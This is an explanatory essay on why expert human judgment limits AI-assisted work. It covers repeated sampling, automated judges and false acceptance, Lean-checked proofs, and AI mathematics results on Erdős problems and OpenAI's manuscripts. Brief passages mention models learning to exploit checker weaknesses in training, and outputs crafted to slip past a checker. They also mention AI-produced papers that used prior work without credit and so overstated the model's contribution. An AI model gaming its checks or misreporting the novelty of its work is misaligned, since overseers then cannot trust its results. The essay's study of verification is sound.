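# Human judgment as the bottleneck in AI-assisted work: checking outputs that a tool cannot referee for itself

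## What does it mean that a tool cannot referee its own output?

Generative AI systems produce text, code, images and video on request, and most can produce several versions as easily as one. Someone or something then has to choose a version or reject them all. A machine can sometimes do this, as a calculator can check a sum. But in much professional work, nothing inside the system can reliably judge the versions, so a person who knows the field has to. Human judgment becomes a bottleneck when versions arrive faster than such people can examine them, because their attention then limits how much usable work comes out.

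Suppose a philosopher believes that nobody deserves blame for what they could not have avoided. She asks a chatbot for objections, and it gives her five grammatical ones within a minute. She still does not know which of them apply to her view and which apply only to a cruder version of it, or whether other philosophers answered the most impressive one decades ago. She can ask the chatbot to rank them, but the ranking is also generated text, and she has to evaluate it much as she evaluates the objections.

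Suppose a documentary maker has an editing system cut an hour-long interview into five four-minute versions. The files play, the sound matches the lips, and the speaker said every sentence. The documentary maker still can't be sure that a given version is fair to what the speaker meant or suits the rest of the film. A long pause before an answer, for example, may be dead air or the best moment in the footage. Editors have criteria for such choices, but only someone who knows what the scene is for can apply them.

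### The terms

Each objection and each cut is a *candidate output*, one of several results that an AI system offers for the same task before anyone has chosen among them. *Ground truth* is an answer or outcome that someone can obtain in practice and use to mark an output right or wrong. For example, the final score of a match is ground truth for a prediction of that score, but the philosopher has no such answer to check against.

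An *exact checker* is a procedure that accepts or rejects an output by fixed rules, such as a test suite that runs a sorting program on a thousand lists and fails it if any list comes out in the wrong order. An *automated judge* is an AI model that scores or ranks outputs, such as a second chatbot that marks each of the first one's objections out of ten. It usually follows a *rubric*, a written list of criteria with scores ("two points if the summary states the notice period"). *Expert judgment* is evaluation by a person who uses knowledge of the field or the purpose to fill in what the written criteria leave out. For example, an editor might keep a botched sentence because the speaker's embarrassment matters to the story.

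*False acceptance* means passing an output that should have failed, as when a screening model accepts a proof with a gap in it. *Verification cost* is the time, skill and evidence needed to tell whether an output is good enough to use. Checking one footnote in a legal brief, for example, might take twenty minutes and access to a law library.

False acceptance drives up verification cost, and Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give the relation exactly. Suppose a screening model passes some candidates to experts and rejects the rest. Let *p* be the share of candidates that are valid, *a* the share of invalid ones that the screen falsely accepts, and *r* the share of valid ones that it wrongly rejects. The experts then review, on average,

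1 + (1 − *p*)*a* / (*p*(1 − *r*))

candidates for each valid one that reaches them. If one candidate in a hundred is valid and there is no screen at all, that comes to 100 reviews. A screen that falsely accepts 10% of the bad candidates and loses 5% of the good ones brings it down to about 11. Accuracy would be a poor guide here, as Nie and colleagues point out, since a screen that rejected everything would be 99% accurate and would find nothing.

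### Two posts from 2025

Computer scientists have long observed that checking a solution can be easier than finding one. The current form of this idea in AI owes much to two blog posts. One of them, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025) by the AI researcher Jason Wei, points out that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku, for example, takes many trials to fill in but very little work to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, however, takes about as much work as adding them. Other tasks are harder to verify than to solve. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years. Wei adds that people can make verification easier by preparing an answer key or a good set of test cases beforehand.

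From this he drew "verifier's law", which holds that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. He listed five properties that make a task verifiable: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of the check tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Andrej Karpathy (2025) made a similar argument in *Verifiability*. He argued that older software automated what people could specify, whereas AI automates what people can verify, because a system can practise a task if it can start again, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each. He expected creative and strategic tasks to lag.

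Both posts are about training, so they are a slightly awkward basis for answering a question about use. Karpathy allowed that a system may still become good at an unverifiable task through imitation or generalization from other tasks. The philosopher's five objections may therefore include an excellent one, but she has no signal that identifies it. Wei's main evidence, that AI has solved most popular benchmarks and that nearly all of them are easy to verify, also has a weakness. He noted himself that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so there is little evidence about the tasks where the law predicts slow progress.

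### What can settle a task

A mechanical check can settle arithmetic or a formal proof, which a proof assistant (a program that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language) either accepts or rejects. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a set of standards for test tasks, offers a useful way to tell whether a mechanical check can settle a given task. Two experts read the task description, and each writes a checking program. If the description is complete, any solution that passes one program will also pass the other.

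The ground truth for a forecast or a drug trial arrives only after somebody has had to choose without it. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, observes that even if an AI agent could design a perfect drug in seconds, the clinical trials would still take years. A laboratory with five candidate molecules and money for one trial will learn about the molecule it tried, but may never learn whether it picked the best of the five. A forecast can be hard to check even after the outcome is known, because a single dry day does not refute a 70% chance of rain.

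Most lawyers would accept that a contract summary should name the parties and give the term, the payments and the conditions for ending the agreement. A carefully written rubric therefore works well for grading one, even though there is no answer key or later result to check it against. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) catalogues the ways a rubric can go wrong. A criterion can be clearly worded and still give the grader no way to apply it. For example, a rubric may require that "totals are correct" without giving the totals, or that "all facts are true" without saying which facts to check, against which sources, and how many errors amount to failure.

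The argument and the film scene are harder still. Competent philosophers who agree on what an objection should do can still disagree about whether this one does it. Judging the film scene also depends on its purpose, since a cut that works in a memorial film may be wrong for a news report. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) separates two abilities that people often lump together as "judgment": deciding what one wants and evaluating what one has. A documentary maker with five cuts may lack either. If she hasn't decided what the scene is for, even an expert editor can't pick the best cut without first deciding that for her.

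Researchers often, understandably, leave this kind of task out. *Good Benchmarks* advises authors to reject tasks such as "make this game more fun", and *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026), a short taxonomy of ways to check a language model's answer, excludes artistic work to keep the problem tractable.

Most real work needs all of these kinds of checks. A program can measure whether the interview cut runs to four minutes. An editor can largely use agreed criteria to check whether it quotes the speaker fairly. Viewing figures will show after the broadcast whether people stayed to the end, and someone who knows the film must judge whether the scene works. AI tests also mix kinds of checks, on a smaller scale. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, splits its 300 tasks into 2,159 rubric items. Some are mechanical, such as whether a required file exists, while an automated judge assesses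 others, such as whether the reasoning is coherent.

In practice, a model's judgment can be mistaken for an exact check. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) warns against having a model decide whether a response describes a picture correctly, turn its decision into "true" or "false", and hand that to a program for an exact check. The program can reliably confirm that the model said "true", but it doesn't check whether the description is correct.

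In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) made the largest attempt to measure the mixture. They gathered 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including mathematics, software, law, journalism and fiction, with 317 million records of what people had accepted, voted for or given prizes to. They predicted those choices in three ways. The first used only checks that a program can run, the second added written criteria scored by a language model, and the third used a model trained directly on the texts and choices. The checks and written criteria together predicted less than the directly trained model in every field, though not on every task. In fiction and academic peer review, the shortfall was between a third and two fifths of the predictable preference. It reached 26% on some tasks in mathematics and 28% on some in software, the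 two fields that people usually treat as mechanically checkable.

On a mathematics question-and-answer site, correctness checks hardly predicted which answer would be accepted, scoring at most 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, while worded criteria such as "every inference warranted, no jumps" reached about 0.65. However, what people accept or vote for is not the same as what is good, and an asker may accept a clear answer over a more rigorous one. Spangher and colleagues claim only to have ruled out several other explanations for the remainder, not to have shown that it is tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that people share and cannot put into words.

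### Three claims that people run together

If "the tool cannot referee its own output" means that the tool cannot judge, it is false as a general statement. The model that Spangher and colleagues trained picked up preferences that their written criteria had missed, so a machine can learn some of the taste that people struggle to put into words, given enough records of human choices. How well a model judges also depends on how people set up the judging. Nie and colleagues asked one fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to screen solutions to competition mathematics problems while wrongly rejecting no more than 5% of the valid ones. Single verdicts could not meet that limit, so they filtered out nothing. Taking many verdicts and counting votes removed 38% of the invalid solutions, and having the model propose specific errors and then check each one separately removed 70%. Whether a tool can judge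 therefore depends on the task and the set-up, and the answer may change with the next model.

A different claim is that the tool may judge well but nobody can confirm it. Nie and colleagues could report those percentages because they had chosen problems with known solutions and hidden the solutions from the model. Without known solutions, the model's verdicts would look the same, but nobody could calculate the percentages. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes how this problem limited a test for automated judges. The test leaves out every criterion that calls for subjective preference, because human annotators could not label those criteria reproducibly. Leaving them out was reasonable, but it means the philosopher cannot use a good score on the test to infer how well a judge ranks objections.

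Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) go further in *Position*, which argues for better ways to expose a model's reasoning to human inspection. They argue that when one AI model evaluates another, there is no external ground truth, and that if training has instilled the same error throughout, repeated samples will agree on it. Their example is an engineer who can look up the documentation that a coding assistant cites but cannot check the habits of reasoning behind its advice. Their argument seems too strong for code, since the engineer can often run the result and ignore the reasoning. It fits the philosopher's case much better because she has nothing to run.

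Experts can supply the confirmation that a tool cannot give its own output. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) notes that the rate at which outputs pass an automated verifier and their quality as humans assess it do not necessarily rise and fall together, so an organization that wants to certify quality has to pay for expert evaluations. The number of evaluations that suffices grows with the inverse square of the quality margin, which is roughly the distance between how good the answers are and how good they have to be. Halving that margin quadruples the bound on the number of evaluations. The reader also needs enough expertise to spot problems. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a study of people working with AI agents, one participant admitted to being unable to "really pick out issues" in the output and went on reading. The easiest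 check that the researchers observed was asking the agent to critique itself, which does not solve the problem because the tool is still judging its own output.

Finally, someone may accept that the tool judges well, and even that experts have confirmed it, and still hold that a person must answer for the result. This objection is about responsibility, so greater accuracy doesn't remove it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, define human verification bandwidth to include the capacity to "underwrite responsibility" as well as to validate and audit. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that if a person is accountable, that person may delegate the checking to an AI system, but someone must check the delegated checking, and the chain ends with a human reviewer. This argument assumes that a person must be accountable. For some kinds of work, a society could instead accept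 a tested error rate plus insurance, without requiring a person to sign off.

When a tool cannot referee its own output, a signature from someone who cannot assess the work either gives little assurance. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), which proposes rules for research partnerships between people and AI, recognizes that a senior scientist may be unable to evaluate a claim from a neighbouring field. It proposes sending the claim to a suitable reviewer and holding back anything that depends on it until the review is complete. The documentary maker is in the same position with an interview in a language she does not speak. If the cut she broadcasts reverses the speaker's meaning, she will receive the complaint, however highly the software ranked that cut. She therefore needs someone who understood the speaker to check it before she signs it off.

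## Why can a system produce a good answer and still fail to pick it out?

The philosopher could have asked her chatbot for fifty objections instead of five. The extra ones would cost almost nothing and make the list more likely to contain a good one. Her chance of ending up with a good one would rise less, because somebody or something still has to find it. Researchers call generating many candidates repeated sampling, and they distinguish *coverage*, the chance that at least one candidate is good, from *selection*, the choice of one candidate. Selection can fail even when the list almost certainly contains a good candidate.

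Let *p* be the chance that any one candidate is good and *n* the number of candidates. If the attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so coverage is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If one objection in twenty is good (*p* = 0.05) and she draws fifty, coverage is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. On average, the fifty will include 2.5 good objections and 47.5 bad ones.

An automated judge now screens the objections, passing 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. On average it accepts 2.25 good objections and 4.75 bad ones, so only about a third of what it accepts is good. This happens because there are nineteen times as many bad objections as good ones, so even a 10% pass rate lets through more bad ones than good. In general, the number of reviews given by the formula of Nie and colleagues is 1 divided by the good share. If a third of the accepted candidates are good,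 an expert reads about three for each good one.

If the judge recognized every good objection, the share of accepted objections that are good would rise only from 32% to 34%. If it instead accepted 1% of bad objections rather than 10%, that share would rise to 83%, because it would accept, on average, only about half a bad objection alongside 2.25 good ones.

Drawing more candidates cannot make up for a judge that accepts too much. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, works out the chance of finishing with a good candidate when the system picks at random among those that the judge accepts. It equals the good share above, multiplied by the chance that the judge accepts anything at all. For the philosopher's numbers, the formula gives these results:

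| Candidates drawn | Coverage | Final choice is good, 10% false acceptance | Final choice is good, 1% false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| 50 | 92% | 32% | 78% |
| 250 | over 99.9% | 32% | 83% |

When there is only one candidate, the judge makes results slightly worse, because it sometimes rejects a good objection and there is no other to use instead. Iyengar found the same effect, much larger, in data from an AI agent that fixes real software bugs. With one attempt per bug, the agent fixed 32.5% of them, but only 25.1% when an automated judge screened that attempt at a mid-range threshold.

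A system can also rank the candidates and take the one with the highest score. Its success then depends on how reliable the judge's highest scores are. This has to be measured, because they may be more or less reliable than its scores on average.

The coverage formula overestimates coverage when people apply it to a whole set of problems, because some problems are much harder than others. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, solved problems from MATH, a standard mathematics set, 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model brought a gain of 1.6 percentage points, instead of the 5 expected if the models failed independently, because the second model tended to fail on the same problems. Likewise, a chatbot may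 have no real chance of finding the good objection to some philosophical positions, however often someone asks.

### What happened when researchers drew 10,000 answers

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) illustrated the difference between coverage and selection in *Large Language Monkeys*. They drew up to 10,000 attempts per problem on four sets of mathematics and programming problems, and up to 250 on a fifth, SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults reported in open-source software. On SWE-bench Lite, a fairly cheap model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system of the time solved 43% with one attempt. Test suites identified the correct attempts, so every gain in coverage was also a gain in success. Five attempts per problem from the DeepSeek model solved more problems than one attempt from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and cost about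 $11 in total against $51.

The mathematics word problems had no test suite. On 128 problems from MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues could calculate this because they had the answer key. They then tried three ways of choosing an answer without the key: taking the most common final answer, taking the answer scored highest by a reward model (a model trained to score responses), and taking a vote weighted by those scores. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the largest improvement from any method was from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems answered correctly. With 10,000 attempts, the system generated the right answer to more than half of the problems but submitted a different one.

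One possible explanation is that the right answers were lucky guesses, with nothing in them for a judge to recognize. To check, Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions that reached the right answer on an easier set of grade-school problems. The reasoning was sound in over 90% of them, even on problems the model rarely got right, so a careful reader would usually have had sound reasoning to recognize. But a judge must also tell right answers from wrong ones, and this check can't show how convincing the wrong ones looked because it included only solutions with right answers.

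Current systems solve most problems of this kind on the first attempt, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest. But the arithmetic still applies when good candidates are rare.

### Why a vote works for sums and not for essays

Majority voting is the simplest way to choose without a judge. A model that gets a sum right only 30% of the time may spread its mistakes over dozens of wrong numbers. The right number then turns up more often than any other, and a program can find it by counting, without checking the arithmetic.

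Majority voting picks the wrong answer when one mistake is more common than the right answer. Brown and colleagues point out that this is why their voting results stopped improving. The extra attempts turned up rare right answers to hard problems, but a rare answer cannot change which answer is the most common. At *p* = 0.05, fifty attempts contain two or three right answers on average, and any mistake that appears more often will outvote them.

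Voting fails at an earlier step for essays and film edits, because no two of them match. Fifty objections to the philosopher's view would get one vote each. A program could group objections that make roughly the same point and count how many are in each group, but the largest group would be the most predictable objection, probably the one in every textbook. If she wants an objection that her colleagues have missed, it may well be in a group of one. Similarly, if all five of the documentary maker's cuts remove the pause before the answer, that may reflect a tendency of the editing system and not the merits of the pause. A vote can still help with a short factual question within a longer piece, such as the year in which an interview took place.

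### When a test accepts the wrong answer

Test suites pick out correct answers better than votes do, but they also accept some wrong ones. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) asked whether a weak model with many attempts could match a strong model with one. They used two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, for which other researchers had since written much more thorough tests. Each model produced at least 200 solutions per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. The study accepted solutions that passed the original tests, then used the thorough tests to check which of those were correct.

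The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted solutions that were wrong. For some weak models, accepted solutions were correct less often than a single unscreened attempt by GPT-4o. No number of further attempts could close that gap, because they would only add accepted solutions of the same quality.

They then penalized mistakes. A correct solution earned one point, a wrong solution that passed the tests lost between zero and eight points, and the score was zero if nothing passed. Even with free computing, the best number of attempts was often below ten. When the penalty for a wrong solution exceeded the reward for a correct one, the best number for a weak model could be zero, meaning that it was better not to use the model for the task. Extra attempts can lower the score because easy tasks yield a correct solution early. The tasks still unsolved after many attempts are mostly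 hard ones, where a solution that finally passes is more likely to be wrong.

Iyengar reports a seemingly opposite result. Across 17 models on the HumanEval tasks, stronger models' wrong solutions passed the original tests more often, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, up to 31% for GPT-4o. The two results can both be true because Iyengar's is a share of wrong solutions and the other is a share of accepted solutions. Suppose, with invented accuracy rates, that a strong model is right 90 times in 100 and a weak one 10 times in 100. If 31% of the strong model's ten wrong solutions pass, about 3% of its accepted solutions are wrong. If 1.5% of the weak model's ninety wrong solutions pass, about 12% of its accepted solutions are wrong.

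A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the same check is worse at catching them. Anyone who measured a check's error rate on last year's model would have to measure it again on this year's. With reward models, Iyengar found that resetting the pass mark for each model removed the effect, but that isn't possible with a pass-or-fail test, which has no pass mark to adjust.

### Asking the system to look again

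Instead of choosing among many answers, a system could try to revise a single one. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied what they call intrinsic self-correction, in which a model tries to improve its first response without any new information, such as a test result or a hint that the answer is wrong. The models struggled to do this on reasoning tasks, and their answers sometimes got worse. In their review of the field, Liu and colleagues add that apparent successes at self-correction tend to depend on outside feedback and disappear when researchers remove it.

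Asking a model to revise an answer raises the selection problem again, because the model has to choose between the old answer and the new one. If it cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, it will change some right answers to wrong ones, which may cancel out any gains from correcting the wrong ones.

Later work is more encouraging. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' written reasoning and let the models continue from there. A range of open models, including some without special training in long reasoning, corrected the errors, sometimes without mentioning them. However, a model's own errors may be harder for it to detect than planted ones, because they were plausible to it when it wrote them. The two studies also test different things, since a model can catch a slip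 halfway through a calculation without judging a finished answer. The philosopher might therefore expect the chatbot to correct some slips as it writes, and still get little from asking "are you sure?" at the end.

### Why training helps most where checks exist

Training on checkable rewards, the kind of practice Karpathy described, adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. In the example, this raises *p* on problems that the checker can mark.

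This also makes selection easier, because a mediocre judge is good enough when most candidates are good. When *p* was 0.05, one-third of the answers accepted by the judge with 10% false acceptance were good. If training raises *p* to 0.5, 90% of the answers the same judge accepts are good. Even if the better model's mistakes are more convincing and false acceptance rises to 31%, about 74% of the accepted answers are still good.

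No checker can grade an objection to a theory of blame, so this process cannot directly raise *p* for such objections. They may still improve if skills carry over from mathematics and code, as Karpathy allowed, but this isn't guaranteed. Developers can also train a reward model on records of human choices and use its scores as the reward. Those scores only imitate human judgment, and they bring false acceptances of their own. Stroebl and colleagues warn that false acceptances also matter during training, because a model may learn to exploit the checker's weaknesses instead of solving the task.

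### What has changed since 2025

Selection has improved, though unevenly. Iyengar compared ways of choosing among answers from a larger open model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, a score that pools many imperfect judges picked a right answer for 86% to 93% of them, against about 81% for a panel of model judges. That is far above the 41% of 2024, but the comparison is loose because the model and the problems differ. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the pooled score reached about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single verdict by one judge. Using nine verdicts instead of one raised accuracy by as much as 4.8 points on the science questions but by almost nothing on the mathematics, where the judges often accepted the same wrong answers.

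What suits one task may therefore hurt on another, so Iyengar recommends running a small pilot. Someone marks a sample of candidates as right or wrong, and a formula uses the resulting error rates of the generator and the judge to find the best split between drawing candidates and checking them. On problems outside the pilot, this method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible split, while every fixed rule tested (such as "use the strongest model") lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. But the pilot needs trustworthy marks. The philosopher would have to grade a few dozen objections herself to learn how far to trust the chatbot's grading, and what she learned might not apply to her next paper.

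Other researchers have studied when a model recognizes right answers better than it produces them, which they call the generation–verification gap. Earlier work had found no such gap for one model on a set of factual questions. *The Future of Facts* (2026) taught models invented facts to control their exposure to each one, and found a gap that appeared reliably, but only within a certain range of exposure. The earlier work probably found no gap because its questions concerned facts the model had seen so often that it could state them as well as it could recognize them. *The Future of Facts* also describes a proposal that the gap closes as a model trains on its own verdicts, and work on other kinds of task where models produce answers better than they verify them. A model's advantage in judging its own work may therefore be temporary, and on some tasks it may not exist at all.

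### Is judging easier than making?

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have argued about this question for years. Paul Christiano holds that judging work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research. A mediocre computer scientist can recognize an important new idea that they couldn't have come up with. Someone who can run experiments on a quantum computer can tell whether it works, even if they could never build it. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike says that people are bad at finding subtle faults in a large body of code, but if a second model points to a suspected fault, they can decide much more easily whether it is one.

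John Wentworth disagrees, and one of his counterexamples comes from computer science. Anybody can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it stops. Christiano replied that a customer does not have to judge every possible program. A customer who cannot tell whether the program they received stops can ask for a plainer one. That seems a fair answer as long as a plainer one exists and the supplier is willing to provide it.

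Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, writes that if he picked an object in his house at random, such as the keyboard or the refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find that it was bad in ways he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't see, and buyers don't know what to pay attention to. In the discussion below the post, Wentworth gives the example of a badly placed screen. He bends his neck to look at it without thinking, his neck hurts later, and he has to investigate a little to connect the two.

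Several people replied that he had changed the claim, because judging can be easier than making without being easy. A buyer who overlooks a refrigerator's faults, for example, still could not have built a better one. Some also doubted that the post described Christiano's view correctly. One said that Christiano thinks it is hard to tell whether someone is good at their job.

The replies seem right about the refrigerator, but they are little help to someone with fifty candidates to assess. If the philosopher takes a working week to write a good objection and an hour to assess one, assessing is about forty times easier, but assessing all fifty will still take her more than a week. Assessing can also be easier than writing and still produce many errors. The judge in the first example accepted only one in ten of the bad objections, yet two-thirds of the objections it accepted were bad.

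Christiano's view fits cases where people know what a good result has to do and where faults show up in use, or at least become obvious once someone points them out. It also helps if people can reject whatever they cannot follow and if an occasional mistake does little harm. A small change to a website usually meets these conditions. Wentworth's view fits cases where people don't know what to look for, where a fault appears only years later, or where a single hidden fault ruins everything. It also fits cases where the producer is trying to get something past the person checking, or where people haven't worked out what they want. Wentworth says he could not write a test for the refrigerator that best serves his long-term values, because he doesn't understand those values well enough.

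Repeated sampling creates a mild version of that last condition even though nobody intends to deceive. A system that draws 250 candidates and keeps whatever passes is selecting for whatever the judge accepts, so some of the candidates it keeps will be bad ones whose flaws the judge tends to miss.

The philosopher can spot some flaws in an objection more easily than others. She knows her position well, so if an objection misreads it, she will probably see that at once, or agree as soon as a colleague points it out. But if somebody answered the same objection in a journal forty years ago, she can't tell that from the text and will find out only if she thinks to look.

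## When an exact checker exists, what is left to judge?

A mathematician with fifty proposed proofs is better off than the philosopher with her fifty objections if the proofs are in a formal language, because a proof assistant can reject every invalid one without anybody reading it. Test suites give programmers a weaker form of the same help. These checkers reduce the human bottleneck, sometimes a great deal, but they don't remove it, because a checker settles only the question that somebody wrote down for it. An expert still has to judge whether that was the right question and whether the answer is worth having.

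### What Lean certifies

Lean is the proof assistant in all the mathematical cases below. A Lean file contains definitions, a statement and a proof. A small program at Lean's core checks that each step of the proof follows, by fixed rules of logic, from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results. If every step passes, the statement follows from the axioms, and a reader need not understand the proof or trust whoever wrote it. The reader still has to check that the proof is complete, because Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step and gives only a warning. This is why *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, mentions that one system's proofs of seven theorems contained no "sorry".

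Lean does not check that the statement means what its author intended. Take a fact about remainders: if the difference between two whole numbers is divisible by 7, both numbers leave the same remainder on division by 7. For example, 17 and 3 differ by 14, and both leave a remainder of 3. Someone might enter this in Lean as:

for all natural numbers *a* and *b*, if 7 divides *a* − *b*, then *a* and *b* leave the same remainder on division by 7.

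The formal statement looks like a faithful copy but is false, because of how Lean subtracts natural numbers. These are 0, 1, 2 and so on, with no negatives, and subtraction has to give a natural number for every pair, so Lean sets 2 − 3 to 0 by convention. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 3, then 7 divides *a* − *b*, yet the remainders are 2 and 3. An AI system could submit a one-line disproof that Lean would rightly accept, and someone who saw only the announcement would think that the system had refuted a basic fact of arithmetic. To repair the statement, its author can declare *a* and *b* to be integers, which include the negatives, or require *a* to be at least as large as *b*.

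The two-expert test from *Good Benchmarks* would catch this mistake if one expert chose integers and the other natural numbers, because their checking programs would disagree about 2 and 3. If both chose natural numbers, the programs would agree and both would be wrong.

### Sixty-three correct answers, thirteen to the intended question

The mathematician Paul Erdős left a large number of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe what happened when Google DeepMind ran an AI agent called Aletheia on the 700 that the site still listed as open in December 2025. Aletheia wrote its solutions in ordinary mathematical prose, and an automated judge within the system passed 212 of them as possibly correct. Mathematicians then examined those. They found 12 ambiguous, in some cases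 because the question itself was open-ended, and graded the other 200:

| Verdict | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not for the problem Erdős intended | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

The mathematicians examined about 15 solutions for each one that answered the intended problem. A perfect formal checker working from the same problem statements would have removed the 137 flawed solutions and left 63, or about five for each useful one. That would have saved the mathematicians a lot of work, but they would still have needed to find the 50 solutions that answered the wrong question.

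Some of those 50 arose because the website or Erdős himself had left out a condition or copied something wrongly. More often, a technical term had two accepted meanings, and Aletheia, which did not have the site's list of conventions, used the wrong one. Problem 75 was harder to diagnose. Aletheia's solution was correct and not trivial, and the website had copied the problem accurately from one of Erdős's papers. The team had to consult outside experts to discover that Erdős had misstated his own problem in that paper.

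Four in five of the correct solutions missed the point, probably because a misstated problem is often much easier than the intended one and so more likely to be solved. This can happen even when few of the listed problems are faulty. Suppose, with invented rates, that 70 of the 700 statements are faulty as the system reads them, and that it solves 70% of those but only 2% of the other 630. It will then solve 49 faulty problems and about 13 sound ones, roughly the proportion in the study, even though nine in ten statements are sound. Someone who checked a random sample of the list beforehand would have found few faults.

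Of the 13 solutions to the intended problems, eight had published predecessors. Aletheia had located five of those in the literature and rediscovered the other three. The remaining five solutions seemed to be new, though the team's experts thought that none of them amounted to a research paper. Feng and colleagues report that the longest and most arduous stage was finding out what the problems meant and whether somebody had already solved them, rather than checking the mathematics. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five during that stage. One answer was in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have realized that they had solved an Erdős problem. The philosopher could likewise miss a reply published in a journal forty years ago.

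A formal proof does not show whether a result is new. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes how GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, which a second AI system then formalized in Lean. The proof of problem 397 was valid, but the problem turned out to be a question from the 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team.

Feng and colleagues gave their failures as much prominence as their successes, on the advice of Terence Tao, a mathematician who set up a public record of AI work on these problems. They argue that people who claim AI speeds up science tend to count only the successes and leave out the hours spent rejecting wrong answers, tracking down subtle errors and searching for earlier work. Their warning is somewhat more credible because they were mostly reporting on their own employer's system.

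### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. Many manuscripts came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI acknowledged that proofs without formal checks might contain errors. It had consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about how to release the work, and the panel did not endorse the findings.

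Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing the news site Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI found these errors in an internal audit and had published about half of the results without full verification. Three withdrawals out of 722 don't show that the error rate is low, because nobody can calculate it until people have checked the rest. As of mid-October, outsiders had independently confirmed few of the claims, and reviewing a major result can take months or years.

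Lean is very good at catching sign errors, so formalizing every manuscript would probably have prevented those withdrawals. The same can't be said of the 14 revisions, for which Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* lists problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. A proof assistant can check the proofs, but it doesn't check citations, and a person has to decide whether a theorem states the intended result under reasonable hypotheses.

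Citations had already caused trouble in August, when OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Experts who read the nearly 250-page paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent publications without properly crediting them. OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the main result for these problems in at least a decade, so the missing citations made the model's contribution look larger than it was.

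A correct proof can also be of little use to people who want to build on it. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among the October results and tried to read the paper. The colleague said that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". The mathematician also asked ChatGPT about the results, and it called at least one of the prominent ones "a serious hallucination". Finding out which of the two models was wrong would take a formal proof or an expert's reading.

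Tao also warned in September that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project has had time to reach its potential (quoted in Willison, 2026). Researchers may respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves. Mathematicians value a hard problem partly for the methods people invent while working on it, so obtaining a correct answer this way can leave the field worse off. Mathematicians have to judge whether that has happened in a given case, because the proof contains no evidence either way.

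### Tests that reject good code and accept bad code

A test suite offers a weaker guarantee than Lean because it tries only some cases, so it can accept wrong programs, as the original HumanEval tests did. Test writers may also accidentally check for one particular way of solving a problem, and then the tests reject other solutions that work.

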